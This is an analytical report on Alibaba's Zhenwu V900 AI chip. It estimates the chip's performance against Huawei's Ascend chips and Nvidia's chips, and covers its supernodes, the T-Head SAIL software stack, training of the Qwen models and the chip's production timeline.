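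Mixture-of-experts models make the full gain harder to reach. Qwen3.8-Max activates 10 of its 512 experts per token, so each expert receives on average only one token in 51. The system has to process about 15,400 tokens in one pass to give each expert an average of 300. A full-length prompt is long enough, but inference software often splits long prompts into smaller pieces. With pieces of 8,192 tokens, each expert receives an average of 160, and the experts' part of the work runs only 1.6 times as fast on the V900 as on the M890. Operators could use larger pieces, but this would require more working memory and make other users wait longer.

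The speedup is much smaller for writing an answer. With 128 users, each expert receives two or three tokens per pass, so memory bandwidth limits the speed on both chips. More users would let the chip do more work per byte of expert weights it reads, but not per byte of key-value cache, because it reads each user's cache for that user alone. In Qwen3.8-Max, 16 attention heads share each set of keys and values, which gives about 16 operations per byte with a 16-bit cache, far fewer than either chip can perform in the time it takes to read a byte.

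A single user would gain even less. In vLLM's single-user test on Blackwell GPUs, reading the parameters should take less than 2 of the 7.5 milliseconds per token, so memory 1.5 times as fast would speed up the answer by at most about 10%.

### The links can also limit the gain

The same model applies to the links between chips, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. At the assumed peak speeds, an M890 needs 750 operations for every byte it sends and a V900 needs 1,500. These figures assume that the published bandwidth is for one direction, and they double if it covers both.

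When every chip computes part of every layer, adding chips leaves each with less arithmetic but almost the same amount of data to send. A layer of Qwen3.8-Max takes about 2.1 billion operations per token, divided among the chips. Each chip sends roughly 60 KB per token for the layer's two all-reduces, in a 16-bit format. The table gives the speeds per chip for large batches, where memory isn't the limit.

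| Chips sharing each layer | Operations per byte sent | M890 | V900 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 | 600 TFLOPS | 1,800 TFLOPS | 3× |
| 32 | 1,020 | 600 TFLOPS | 1,220 TFLOPS | 2× |
| 64 | 500 | 400 TFLOPS | 600 TFLOPS | 1.5× |

These are upper limits, because the roofline model assumes that a chip can calculate and send data at the same time. If the chips stop calculating during every exchange, the gain with 16 chips falls from 3 times to about 2.4 times. The links also become a tighter limit if the chips calculate in FP8 but still exchange 16-bit numbers. With 16 chips, the V900 would then be only 2.1 times as fast as the M890, even if calculation and communication overlapped perfectly.

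The larger memory partly makes up for this. A model that needs 24 M890s fits on 16 V900s. With fewer chips sharing each layer, each chip does more arithmetic for every byte it sends.

Network cards limit how fast data moves between supernodes. Suppose a training run on M890s takes 30 seconds to compute each batch and another second to average the gradients across the network. With the same number of V900s and the same network cards, the computation takes 10 seconds and the averaging still takes one. Each batch takes 11 seconds instead of 31, which is 2.8 times as fast.

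## Is it the most powerful Chinese AI chip?

Alibaba hasn't published enough to show that the V900 is the most powerful Chinese AI chip. The V900 is probably faster at raw arithmetic than the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei already sells. It may or may not be faster than the Ascend 960DT, which Huawei plans to have ready in the same quarter as the V900. The V900's memory is larger than the 950DT's and smaller than the 960DT's.

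### What Alibaba claims

Eddie Wu called the V900 the most powerful AI chip "in China today", a claim ChinaTechNews also quotes. That includes Nvidia's chips as well as Chinese ones. Nvidia sold one of these, the H800, in China until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. The H800 has slower links than the H100 but the same peak speed in the formats that AI uses, including about 2 PFLOPS in dense FP8.

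T-Head's narrower version of the claim, which Zhang reported, covers only Chinese chips and only computing performance. Alibaba Cloud's November statement, which 凤凰网 carried, calls these chips 中国自研, or "self-developed" in China. The phrase refers to who designed a chip, not where it is made.

T-Head's version of the claim is the easiest to check. "Computing performance" usually means peak arithmetic speed, so T-Head would only have to publish the V900's dense FLOPS in each number format and name the product the figures apply to. The same chip can have different peaks in different products. Huawei's figures for the 950DT, for example, are about 14% higher in its supernode than in its eight-chip Atlas 650E server. Wu's version isn't limited to computing performance, so outsiders would also need the V900's memory bandwidth and its results in a standard test such as MLPerf, in which companies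 run the same models under common rules.

The word "today" is also a problem, since customers can't buy a V900 until 2027. The V900 qualifies only if the claim includes announced chips, in which case Huawei's 960DT qualifies too. Huawei gave that chip's new date on 17 September, five days before Wu's keynote.

### What Huawei has published

Huawei uses the 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, its current supernode. Huawei's product page gives the totals for a cabinet of 64 chips, which work out to 0.49 PFLOPS per chip in FP16, 0.92 in FP8 and 1.78 in MXFP4. Each chip has 96 GB of memory, less than half as much as the V900, and memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s.

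The figures for the 960DT are less firm. 理財周刊 lists 288 GB of memory, 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 2 PFLOPS in FP8, 4 PFLOPS in FP4 and 2.2 TB/s between chips. Huawei's press release for its next supernode, the Atlas 960E, supports the FP8 and FP4 figures. The release, which appears in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), gives 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) in FP8 and 16 EFLOPS in FP4 for 4,096 chips, or about 1.95 and 3.9 PFLOPS per chip.

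The memory figure fits less well. Huawei promised in its keynote up to 1 petabyte (PB) of HBM in the same supernode, according to DoNews' *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (2026). That is 244 GB for each of the 4,096 chips, while chips with 288 GB would add up to 1.18 PB. Huawei may have rounded down, but even 244 GB is more than the V900 has.

Huawei's plans can also change before a product is released. It once planned a 144 GB memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, but the 950DT came out with that bandwidth and 96 GB. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, the analyst Peddie (2026) cautions that some of the numbers from Huawei's September conference still need to be confirmed by a datasheet.

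Huawei has split the 960 into two chips. The 960DT is for training and generating answers, and the 960PR is mainly for processing prompts. Huawei expects the 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The air-cooled 960 supernode goes on sale in the third quarter and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth, according to Wallstreetcn. If Alibaba can offer V900 supernodes soon after the chip enters mass production, it could have a few months without competition from Huawei's new system.

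### When would the V900 lead in arithmetic?

Any estimate of the V900's speed depends on an unconfirmed figure for the M890, 0.6 PFLOPS in FP16. That figure could be for sparse computation, and T-Head could have compared the V900 in FP4 with the M890 in FP8. The table estimates the V900's FP8 speed for each combination, assuming speed doubles each time the number of bits halves.

| M890's 0.6 PFLOPS | Formats compared | V900, dense FP8 | Against the 950DT | Against the 960DT |
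|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Same for both chips | 3.6 PFLOPS | 3.9× | 1.8× |
| Sparse | Same for both chips | 1.8 PFLOPS | 2.0× | 0.9× |
| Dense | V900 in FP4, M890 in FP8 | 1.8 PFLOPS | 2.0× | 0.9× |
| Sparse | V900 in FP4, M890 in FP8 | 0.9 PFLOPS | 1.0× | 0.5× |

The V900 beats the 960DT only in the first row. That row uses the plainest reading of T-Head's claim, and T-Head had no need to mix formats because both of its chips support FP4. The M890's speed is the bigger uncertainty. For the V900 to beat the 960DT, the M890 must reach at least 0.65 PFLOPS in dense FP8, or about 0.33 in FP16. The H800 is about as fast as the 960DT in FP8, so Wu's broader claim also requires roughly that speed from the M890.

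The V900 leads the 950DT in three rows and is about level with it in the fourth. T-Head's claim is therefore plausible for Chinese chips in commercial use in September 2026.

Even in the first row, the 960DT could be the faster chip for some work. Suppose the V900 reaches 3.6 PFLOPS in FP8 and reads its memory at 6 TB/s, as assumed in the previous section's examples. When the chips process one token at a time, memory speed limits both, and the 960DT is 1.6 times as fast because it reads at 9.6 TB/s. The V900 matches the 960DT at about 160 tokens processed together and reaches its full lead at 300. Under these assumptions, the V900 would be better for training and for reading long prompts, and the 960DT would be better for generating answers for a small number of users.

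The V900 would lead in both kinds of work if it had six stacks of HBM4 (about 12.3 TB/s), but not with fast HBM3E (about 7.4 TB/s).

### How it compares with other chips

Rubin is Nvidia's newest data-centre generation, and Google's TPU 8t is a chip for training. The empty cells are figures that T-Head hasn't published.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak speed, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu V900 | 216 GB | | |
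| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.92 PFLOPS in FP8, 1.78 in FP4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT (announced) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 1.95 PFLOPS in FP8, 3.9 in FP4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.30 PFLOPS in FP8, no FP4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 17.5 PFLOPS in FP8, 35 in FP4 |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 12.6 PFLOPS in FP4 |

In FP8, the V900 is about three times as fast as the H20 on the lowest estimate and twelve times as fast on the highest. The H20 is weak in arithmetic by design, so the TPU 8t is a more demanding comparison. On the highest estimate, the V900 would reach 7.2 PFLOPS in FP4, which is 57% of the TPU's speed with the same amount of memory, and Rubin would be about five times as fast as the V900. The comparisons with the TPU and Rubin don't contradict T-Head's claim, which covers only Chinese designs, but they show that the V900's 216 GB of memory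 is a poor guide to its speed.

Zhang names Hygon, Biren, Enflame, MetaX and Moore Threads as other Chinese AI chipmakers but gives no specifications. The metering proposal *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* puts Hygon's K100-AI at 0.192 PFLOPS in FP16, about 40% of the speed of Huawei's 950DT. Huawei is the more serious rival, at least among the companies with figures available to compare.

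理財周刊 points out that some commentators have compared the V900's 216 GB capacity with the 960PR's 2.4 TB/s memory bandwidth, which is meaningless because the two figures measure different things. The magazine itself compares link speeds, and describes 1.2 TB/s for the V900 and 2.2 TB/s for each of the two 960 chips as figures on the same basis, but T-Head hasn't said whether its figure counts one direction or both.

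Huawei's product page for the 950DT gives 1.68 TB/s and marks the figure as bidirectional, so each chip can send 0.84 TB/s. If the 960DT's figure also counts both directions, that chip can send 1.1 TB/s. The V900 would send 1.2 TB/s if T-Head counts one direction, slightly more than the 960DT, but 0.6 TB/s if T-Head counts both, less than the 950DT.

### How the supernodes compare

The same uncertainty affects comparisons of whole supernodes. Huawei lists the Atlas 950's total link bandwidth as 1.72 PB/s. That is 1,024 chips at 1.68 TB/s each, so it counts both directions. The same number of V900s at 1.2 TB/s would have 1.23 PB/s. If T-Head also counts both directions, Huawei's current system has 40% more bandwidth. If T-Head counts only one, the V900 total for both directions is 2.46 PB/s, and Alibaba's system has 43% more.

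T-Head has promised only "more than 1,000" chips, so the V900 column below uses 1,024 to match the Atlas 950. Most totals are calculated from single-chip figures.

| | Atlas 950 | V900 supernode | Atlas 960E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 | 1,024 (assumed) | 4,096 |
| Accelerator memory | 98 TB | 221 TB | Up to 1,000 TB |
| Speed in FP8 | 0.94 EFLOPS | | 8 EFLOPS |
| Link bandwidth, both directions | 1.72 PB/s | 1.23 or 2.46 PB/s | About 9 PB/s, if 2.2 TB/s counts both |
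| Availability | In commercial use | Chip due in the first quarter of 2027 | Second half of 2027 |

The V900 system has more than twice the accelerator memory of the Atlas 950, which makes it much better suited to models of several trillion parameters. Training the 10-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needed 160 TB before activations, so it would fit in one V900 supernode but not in one Atlas 950. The Atlas 950's accelerators have only 98 TB, so the 256 TB that Huawei advertises under a single addressing scheme must include the servers' slower main memory.

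The Atlas 960E is much larger than either. Even on the highest estimate, 1,024 V900s would reach 3.7 EFLOPS in FP8, less than half of Huawei's figure. To match that figure, Alibaba would need about 2,200 V900s in one supernode on the same estimate, or about 4,400 if each chip reaches 1.8 PFLOPS.

Huawei connects so many chips using near-packaged optics (NPO), which turns electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the accelerator, according to Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026). In the Atlas 960E, 5,500 of these optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules. Huawei says this cuts power use by more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per accelerator, and doubles the time the system runs without a fault.

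The Atlas 960E is not a finished product. According to Wallstreetcn, Huawei's 2025 plan was for an Atlas 950 system with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. The machine it showed in July 2026 had 1,024, and its product page now lists that as the maximum. Alibaba's supernode of more than 1,000 V900s could also end up smaller.

Alibaba and Huawei claim similar design limits for the size of their clusters. Alibaba says it can connect 500,000 V900s, and Huawei says it can connect 512,000 Ascend chips through two layers of switches, or up to a million with a different wiring scheme.

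### Does one chip's peak matter?

理財周刊 calls the "most powerful" claim one-sided. It argues that a threefold gain over an older chip can't show that the V900 beats the Ascend when Alibaba has published neither FLOPS figures nor an independent test. It adds that the company making the strongest claim has disclosed the least. Peddie, more mildly, writes that Alibaba hasn't released enough architectural detail or standard test results for a direct comparison with Nvidia's current chips, and that the claim to be China's most powerful rests on Alibaba's word.

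Both also think the single chip is the less interesting part of the announcement. Peddie argues that Alibaba needs enough computing speed, memory, link bandwidth and software for thousands of chips to work together efficiently, but doesn't need to match Nvidia on every specification. 理財周刊 sees the growth of Alibaba's supernodes from 128 chips to more than 1,000 as the real advance. It would judge a chip by its performance per watt, its performance per dollar and the share of its peak speed that a large cluster actually uses.

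That share can easily outweigh a difference in peak speed. According to DoNews, a Huawei simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster found that utilisation improved 2.75-fold when supernodes of about 4,000 chips replaced eight-chip servers. On that figure, a chip with half the peak speed would do more useful work in supernodes than the faster chip would in eight-chip servers. However, Huawei sells supernodes, and eight-chip servers are a weak baseline. A V900 supernode should get some of the same benefit. Software also determines how much of the hardware customers actually use, as the research group Epoch AI notes in its analysis of Huawei's roadmap.

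Accounting for power use could also reverse a ranking. Huawei's 64-chip cabinet uses about 100 kilowatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per accelerator including the cabinet's other parts. Alibaba's AL128 rack, built for earlier chips, can supply up to 350 kilowatts to 128 accelerators, or 2.7 kilowatts each. If a V900 rack used 2.7 kilowatts per chip and each chip were twice as fast as a 950DT, Alibaba's system would do only about 14% more arithmetic per watt than Huawei's. The V900 may well use less, but T-Head hasn't published its power consumption.

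The argument about whole systems is a good reason to take the V900 seriously even if its peak speed is ordinary. But it doesn't support Alibaba's claim, which was about the chip's computing performance. It also doesn't obviously favour Alibaba over Huawei, which makes the same argument for its own supernodes and has announced a larger one.

Peddie also considers Alibaba's installed base more significant than a comparison of peak speeds. Alibaba had delivered 560,000 Zhenwu chips by May and now counts more than 650 enterprise customers. These sales show that T-Head can supply and support chips in large numbers, but all of the chips were older models, so the sales aren't evidence of what the V900 can do.

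Huawei's installed base is also large. It has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with its older Ascend 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Wallstreetcn gives the same number for the newer 950, but DoNews agrees with TechNode. If each supernode has the standard 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 accelerators, not counting any in ordinary servers. Huawei and Nvidia each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to a Bernstein Research report that Zhang cites. Bernstein expected Huawei's share to rise to about 50% in 2026 and Nvidia's to fall to about 8%, which would leave roughly 42% for Alibaba and all other suppliers combined.

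## What work is it meant for, and what software runs on it?

T-Head designed the V900 to train models with a trillion or more parameters and to run AI agents on a large scale, according to Jessie Wu. Customers can't try the V900 for either yet, so the evidence comes from the M890, which uses the same software stack. The M890 already serves models of more than 2 trillion parameters to paying users. Alibaba says it is also training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, but has given few details.

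### Training very large models

The length of a training run depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and estimates of the V900's speed differ by a factor of four. Suppose Alibaba trains a model with 10 trillion parameters, of which 300 billion are active for each token, about the same share as in its newest model. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 40 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 V900s would need about two months if each reaches 3.6 PFLOPS in FP8, the highest estimate in the previous section. At the lowest estimate, 0.9 PFLOPS, they would need almost eight months. Alibaba released its last two flagship models about three months apart, so in the slower case it would probably need several times as many chips to keep that pace.

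Mixture-of-experts models also need fast links to carry data between experts. In Qwen3.8-Max, sending a token's 16 KB of data to 10 experts and back in each of 92 layers adds up to about 30 MB per token, if nearly all the experts are on other chips. The table compares how many tokens per second one V900 could handle at each limit, assuming 1,800 TFLOPS of compute, as earlier.

| Limit | Tokens per second per chip |
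|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 1,800 TFLOPS | 9,500 |
| Direct links at 1,200 GB/s in one direction | 40,000 |
| Direct links at 600 GB/s in one direction | 20,000 |
| Network card at 50 GB/s | 1,700 |

The direct links are fast enough under either interpretation of T-Head's figure. Using the network card instead would leave the chip idle more than 80% of the time, so all the experts in a layer should stay within one supernode.

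The last stage of training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. For an agent, a single attempt can take many thousands of tokens, which the chips have to generate one after another. Alibaba already offers customers this kind of training as Agentic RL on its model platform, Bailian (called Model Studio outside China). A chip that does both training and inference well lets the operator move chips between generating attempts and updating the model, without converting the model for different hardware.

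### Running AI agents

An agent works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and reading the results before deciding on the next step. One user request can therefore lead to hundreds of calls to the model. In May, Alibaba described this traffic as frequent, unpredictable bursts that overwhelm conventional clusters.

Each call includes almost everything from the calls before it. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls and its context grows by 1,000 tokens each time. The chips would process 20.1 million tokens if they started afresh at every call, but keeping the key-value cache between calls reduces that to the 200,000 new tokens, about 1% as many.

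However, Qwen3.8-Max's cache for one agent at 200,000 tokens takes about 19 GB of memory in a 16-bit format, and that memory sits idle while the agent waits for a tool to finish. The operator could instead move the cache to the server's main memory or solid-state drives and fetch it when the tool finishes. Fetching it at 50 GB/s takes about 0.4 seconds. Recomputing it would occupy 64 M890s for about 1.8 seconds at the speed assumed earlier, or 64 V900s for 0.6 seconds. Fetching is therefore still better on the V900, but by a smaller margin.

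The V900's extra memory suits this work because the chips can hold caches for more agents. Its faster arithmetic helps mainly when agents process long documents or tool results.

### Which Qwen models would need it?

Sources differ slightly on which models Alibaba plans to build with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. Media OutReach's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a press release from the day of the V900's launch, gives that range for two series, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, while Reuters' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026) describes a single new model. Qwen 4.5 may have about 5 trillion parameters and Qwen 5 about 10 trillion, but Alibaba hasn't given a specific size for either.

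Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November with 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max, as 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports. It activates 71 billion of them per token, down from 95 billion, and uses a new form of sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only part of the context. A copy of the model therefore takes up about as much memory as before, but the chips do less arithmetic and read fewer parameters for each token. In the earlier example of 16 V900s with an assumed bandwidth of 4 TB/s each, the maximum speed for one user with a short context would rise from about 650 to about 870 tokens per second.

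The new model is also cheaper for agents. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum. Alibaba cut the price of ordinary input by 25% and of cached input by 70%. Cached input, which is text the model processed in an earlier call, makes up most of what a long-running agent sends.

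Better model design can thus reduce the amount of hardware needed. Alibaba reported in September that its new architecture had cut training costs by nearly 90% in a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展* (2026). If a similar saving carries over to the larger models, the training times estimated above are too long. But the parameters of a 10-trillion-parameter model would still take up the same amount of memory.

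Alibaba has said little about the larger models since November. Its prepared remarks for the 19 November earnings call, published in Chinese in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), cover Qwen4-Max but do not mention Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5. 凤凰网 reported that in a statement the same day, Alibaba Cloud promised only to release smaller Qwen 4 models as open source.

### What the M890 already runs

Alibaba Cloud began renting out its groups of 64 M890s on 12 August, first from its data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. 钟 describes the service as the company's first supernode on a public cloud, and as the first supernode in China to run a model of more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max run on these groups for outside users. Developers can also use the service through Bailian without renting chips.

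This is good evidence that T-Head's chips, links and software can together run very large models. Kimi K3 is a particularly useful case because another company, Moonshot, designed it, so Alibaba couldn't fit the model to its chip from the start. On the November call, Alibaba said the service had sold steadily more since August and was now in large-scale commercial use.

Alibaba hasn't published how fast the models run on the M890, how many users a group of 64 chips can serve or what each token costs to produce. The M890 can serve Kimi K3, but without those figures it is unclear whether it does so competitively.

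### Is Alibaba training Qwen on its own chips?

Eddie Wu said on the November call that training of the next-generation model had already begun on "this year's generation of T-Head chips" (今年这一代平头哥芯片), according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：未来绝大部分模型会完全依赖于国产芯片做训练* (2026). Wu didn't name the chip in that sentence, but it is almost certainly the M890, because the prepared remarks date the M890's rollout to 2026 and describe the V900 as a chip for 2027.

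The model has no name either. Qwen4-Max had come out three days earlier, so "next-generation" probably means Qwen 4.5 or a later model. A 5-trillion-parameter model would be awkward to train on M890s. Conventional mixed-precision training would require at least 556 M890s in nine groups of 64, and much of the traffic between groups would have to go through network cards. A single supernode of 1,000 V900s could hold the whole model during training.

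Wu also said that T-Head's new generation would fully support training ultra-large models in the first quarter of 2027. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports this as an expectation, which suggests that Alibaba's current chips fall short in some way. The schedule is tight, since Alibaba plans to start mass production of the V900 in that same quarter and doesn't expect large-scale commercial use of V900 supernode clusters until the second.

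The announcement matters because Chinese AI companies have usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones only for inference, as 定焦One's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) explains. But "training" could mean all of pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text, only the much shorter post-training that follows, or experiments on a small version of the model. Alibaba hasn't specified how many chips it is using, how much of the run they will handle or whether Nvidia chips are doing the rest.

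Wu predicted that, as production grows in 2027 and 2028, most models from Alibaba, its partners and its customers will depend entirely on domestic chips for both pre-training and post-training, according to 陈杨园 (2026), in *阿里财报会释放对国产芯片信心*. A week after the call, DoNews still described large-model training as the next step for T-Head's chips, after their use in inference for hundreds of companies.

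Training of smaller models is better documented. The carmaker Xpeng has moved intelligent-driving models from GPUs to a Zhenwu cloud cluster, where it trains them, according to 量子位's *亮出“中国最强AI芯片”还不够，平头哥又甩出一手开源* (2026). Such models are usually far smaller than Qwen, so training them doesn't show whether thousands of chips can work on one job for months.

The V900 may at first be used more for training than for inference. 陈婷 (2026) reports in *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年* that Alibaba will give its flagship chips to large-model training before other work, and to its own models before those of close partners. The company plans to buy other Chinese chips for some of its inference. Customers who want V900s to run agents may therefore have to wait, even though T-Head advertises the chip for that purpose.

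### T-Head SAIL, the software stack

Most AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. T-Head SAIL is the equivalent platform for Zhenwu chips. It connects frameworks such as PyTorch to the hardware, compiles programs into instructions the chip can execute, and supplies fast versions of common calculations.

钟 lists four frameworks that work with it on the M890. Developers use PyTorch to build and train models, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM to split a large training job across many chips. SGLang and vLLM run finished models for users.

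T-Head opened the software in two steps. In July, it announced the open-source project at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and made a development kit, drivers, analysis tools and documentation available for download. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reported at the time that T-Head had open-sourced the stack. That was a generous description, because developers may not be able to read and change the source code of software they can download. On 23 September, the day after the V900's launch, T-Head listed the projects it had released as source code and those it had yet to release. The table groups them by function, based on 量子位's account.

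| Part of SAIL | What it does | Open source by September | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework adapters | Let existing frameworks use Zhenwu chips | PyTorch-for-sail | TensorFlow and JAX versions |
| Code migration | Converts existing source code | sailify | |
| Kernel tools | Help developers write their own kernels | Triton-for-sail | |
| Acceleration libraries | Provide fast matrix multiplication and attention | DeepGEMM-for-sail, FlashAttention-for-sail | |
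| Inference engine | Runs finished models | | T-Head's own engine |
| Communication libraries | Move data between chips | | PCCL, DeepEP-for-sail |
| Debugging and monitoring | Find faults and bottlenecks | | Source code of the tools |

The communication libraries are the most important omission for the V900, because a supernode of more than 1,000 chips depends heavily on them. As of September, outside developers couldn't inspect or improve them.

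T-Head also uses Alibaba's model-sharing site, ModelScope, to offer 39 models that are adapted to its chips and use lower-precision number formats. They include versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and users had downloaded them more than 348,000 times by September.

### How CUDA programs move to a Zhenwu chip

The amount of work depends on how directly a program controls the Nvidia chip.

A program written entirely in PyTorch is the easiest to move to the Zhenwu. It calls operations such as matrix multiplication by name, and PyTorch selects the version for whatever chip is present. PyTorch-for-sail supplies the Zhenwu versions, so the program may need no changes, or only a new device name.

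Kernels written in Triton, a language for programming AI chips, need a different compiler to run on a Zhenwu chip. The source code can often stay the same, but its settings may be wrong. For example, a kernel may cut a table into pieces that fit an Nvidia chip's fast working memory. On a Zhenwu chip, that kernel can still give correct results but run slowly because the pieces are the wrong size.

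CUDA code written in C++ needs to be translated, and T-Head's tool for this is sailify. AMD's counterpart, HIPIFY, replaces each CUDA command (to reserve memory or start a kernel, for instance) with AMD's equivalent. This works well for commands that have a direct equivalent, but it can't translate a library available only in compiled form, and instructions specific to Nvidia's tensor cores have no automatic replacement.

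The fastest kernels use those instructions. Examples include FlashAttention and DeepGEMM, a matrix multiplication library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. T-Head provides separate versions of both, so its customers don't have to adapt them, but a company with its own highly tuned kernels has to adapt those itself.

### Do customers really not have to change their code?

Alibaba Cloud promised in an August announcement that customers could move to the M890 without modifying their code, according to 钟. The developers in 量子位's article did more than move their existing code over.

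After the move, Xpeng's engineers used SAIL's analysis tools to find bottlenecks, then optimised individual operations and the framework. Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, has adapted the leading models to the 810E and M890 for inference. In September it was still working on shorter number formats, balancing the load between experts, running prompt processing and text generation separately, and sparse attention. The social media company Xiaohongshu built an AI agent to migrate its recommendation models and optimise their kernels, which suggests that the migration required changes.

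The promise is plausible for customers who only need to get a standard model running in one of the four supported frameworks. It doesn't hold for custom kernels, or for customers who need an unusual model to run fast. T-Head doesn't really dispute this. Lu Shenghua, who runs its software ecosystem, said customers worry most about the cost of migration, and 量子位 describes SAIL as minimizing "necessary" adaptation rather than avoiding it.

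The amount of work remaining is harder to judge. The article relies largely on T-Head's presentation and doesn't report how many engineers these companies needed, how long they took or how their speed compared with the Nvidia chips they had used before. It mentions that most businesses would find a model running at 30% to 40% of its former efficiency unacceptable, but this is a hypothetical case, not a result on Zhenwu chips.

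The work also continues as new models bring new operations. Qwen4-Max relies on sparse attention, one of the features Ant was still adapting two months before the model's release. The V900 will require more work, because kernels must be changed to use its new scale formats and block sizes. Programs for the M890 should run on the V900 fairly easily if the newer chip refines the same architecture, as T-Head's roadmap suggests, but they may not be three times as fast from the start.

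### The 35-hour kernel test

AI models could take over some of this work. Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours optimizing a kernel for the M890 and made it ten times as fast. Alibaba gave the model a description of the task and access to the chip, which it hadn't encountered in training. The model made more than 1,000 tool calls without human help.

Work like this suits an agent because the agent can measure its progress. It writes a version of the kernel, compiles it, checks the output against a correct answer and times it, then changes something and tries again. Each attempt gives a clear result, so even a model with no prior information about the chip can learn which changes help.

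Making one kernel ten times as fast usually speeds up the whole program by much less. If the kernel accounted for 10% of the running time, the program would speed up by about 10%. At 50%, it would run 1.8 times as fast. Alibaba described the kernel as production-grade but didn't identify the model it was for or publish the code. The test was internal, and its baseline may have been weak. The result is better evidence about Qwen3.7-Max, and about how much room there was to improve T-Head's software, than about the speed of the M890.

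In a later test, Qwen3.8 adapted SGLang to run Qwen3.8-Flash on a T-Head chip that was new to the model, and raised the throughput of one running copy of Qwen3.8-Flash by 96%, according to IT168. This measurement covers the whole process of serving a model, so customers would notice the full gain. IT168 doesn't name the chip or describe the starting point. If the starting point was a rough first version of the software, human engineers might have achieved much of the same improvement.

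### The Yitian processors

Agents also need ordinary processors to run most of their tools. In the kernel test, for example, the server's main processor probably compiled each new version, while the model ran on accelerators.

T-Head plans to launch two new server processors, the Yitian 720 and 730, in the third quarter of 2027. The 720 is meant to have faster cores, more cores and better energy efficiency, Jessie Wu reports. The 730 will use cores that T-Head designed itself, with up to 1.4 times the integer performance of the current Yitian 710 at the same clock speed. T-Head hasn't announced the 730's clock speed.

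The Yitian 750, which comes after these two, matters for the V900 mainly because it links directly to Zhenwu chips over ICN. Accelerators usually communicate with the main processor over PCIe, the standard connection inside servers. A full-width PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 63 GB/s in each direction, so bringing back the 19 GB cache of the agent in the earlier example would take 0.3 seconds. If the 750 had an ICN connection of 300 GB/s, a quarter of the V900's total, this would take 0.06 seconds. Operators could then keep the caches of waiting agents in the processor's cheaper memory and bring them back with very little delay.

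T-Head hasn't given a speed or a launch date for the 750. The first V900 servers will have to use a different processor, since even the 720 and 730 are due about half a year after the V900 goes on sale.

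## When will it be made, by whom and in what numbers?

Alibaba plans to start mass production of the V900 in the first quarter of 2027, two quarters earlier than it planned in May. It hasn't named the manufacturer or said how many chips it expects to get. Supply will probably limit the numbers more than demand will, because Alibaba already has too few AI chips for its workload.

### How the date moved

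| Product | Plan in May 2026 | Plan in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V900 chip | Third quarter of 2027 | Mass production and sale in the first quarter of 2027 |
| V900 supernode | Not given | Launch in the first quarter of 2027, large-scale commercial use in the second |
| J900 chip | Third quarter of 2028 | 2028 |

The May dates come from the roadmap that TrendForce reported. T-Head moved the V900 to an earlier date at the September launch, and Alibaba confirmed the new date with its quarterly results on 19 November. Alibaba also said in the results that the V900 supernode would launch in the first quarter, according to 程 (2026) in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. On the earnings call that day, Eddie Wu said large-scale commercial use of V900 supernode clusters would come in the second quarter, according to 中财网's text of the call. The two dates are compatible if Alibaba delivers a few supernodes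 first and larger numbers later.

T-Head attributes the earlier date to demand. Its vice-president Gao Hui told 网易 that T-Head can't wait because its customers can't. Lu Shenghua said that China is short of computing power and that the earlier date is meant to get the chip onto Alibaba's cloud sooner. 理財周刊 sees the change as a sign of anxiety about that shortage.

Alibaba wanted an earlier date because of demand, and Lu partly explained how it became possible. Getting from a fully tested chip to servers in a data centre normally takes about a year, Lu said, and Alibaba Cloud's server team is working to shorten that. T-Head was still testing samples in late September 2026, so at the normal pace servers would have reached data centres in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest, which was the original date. Most of the time saved may therefore come from building servers and preparing software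 during the tests, rather than from finishing the chip sooner.

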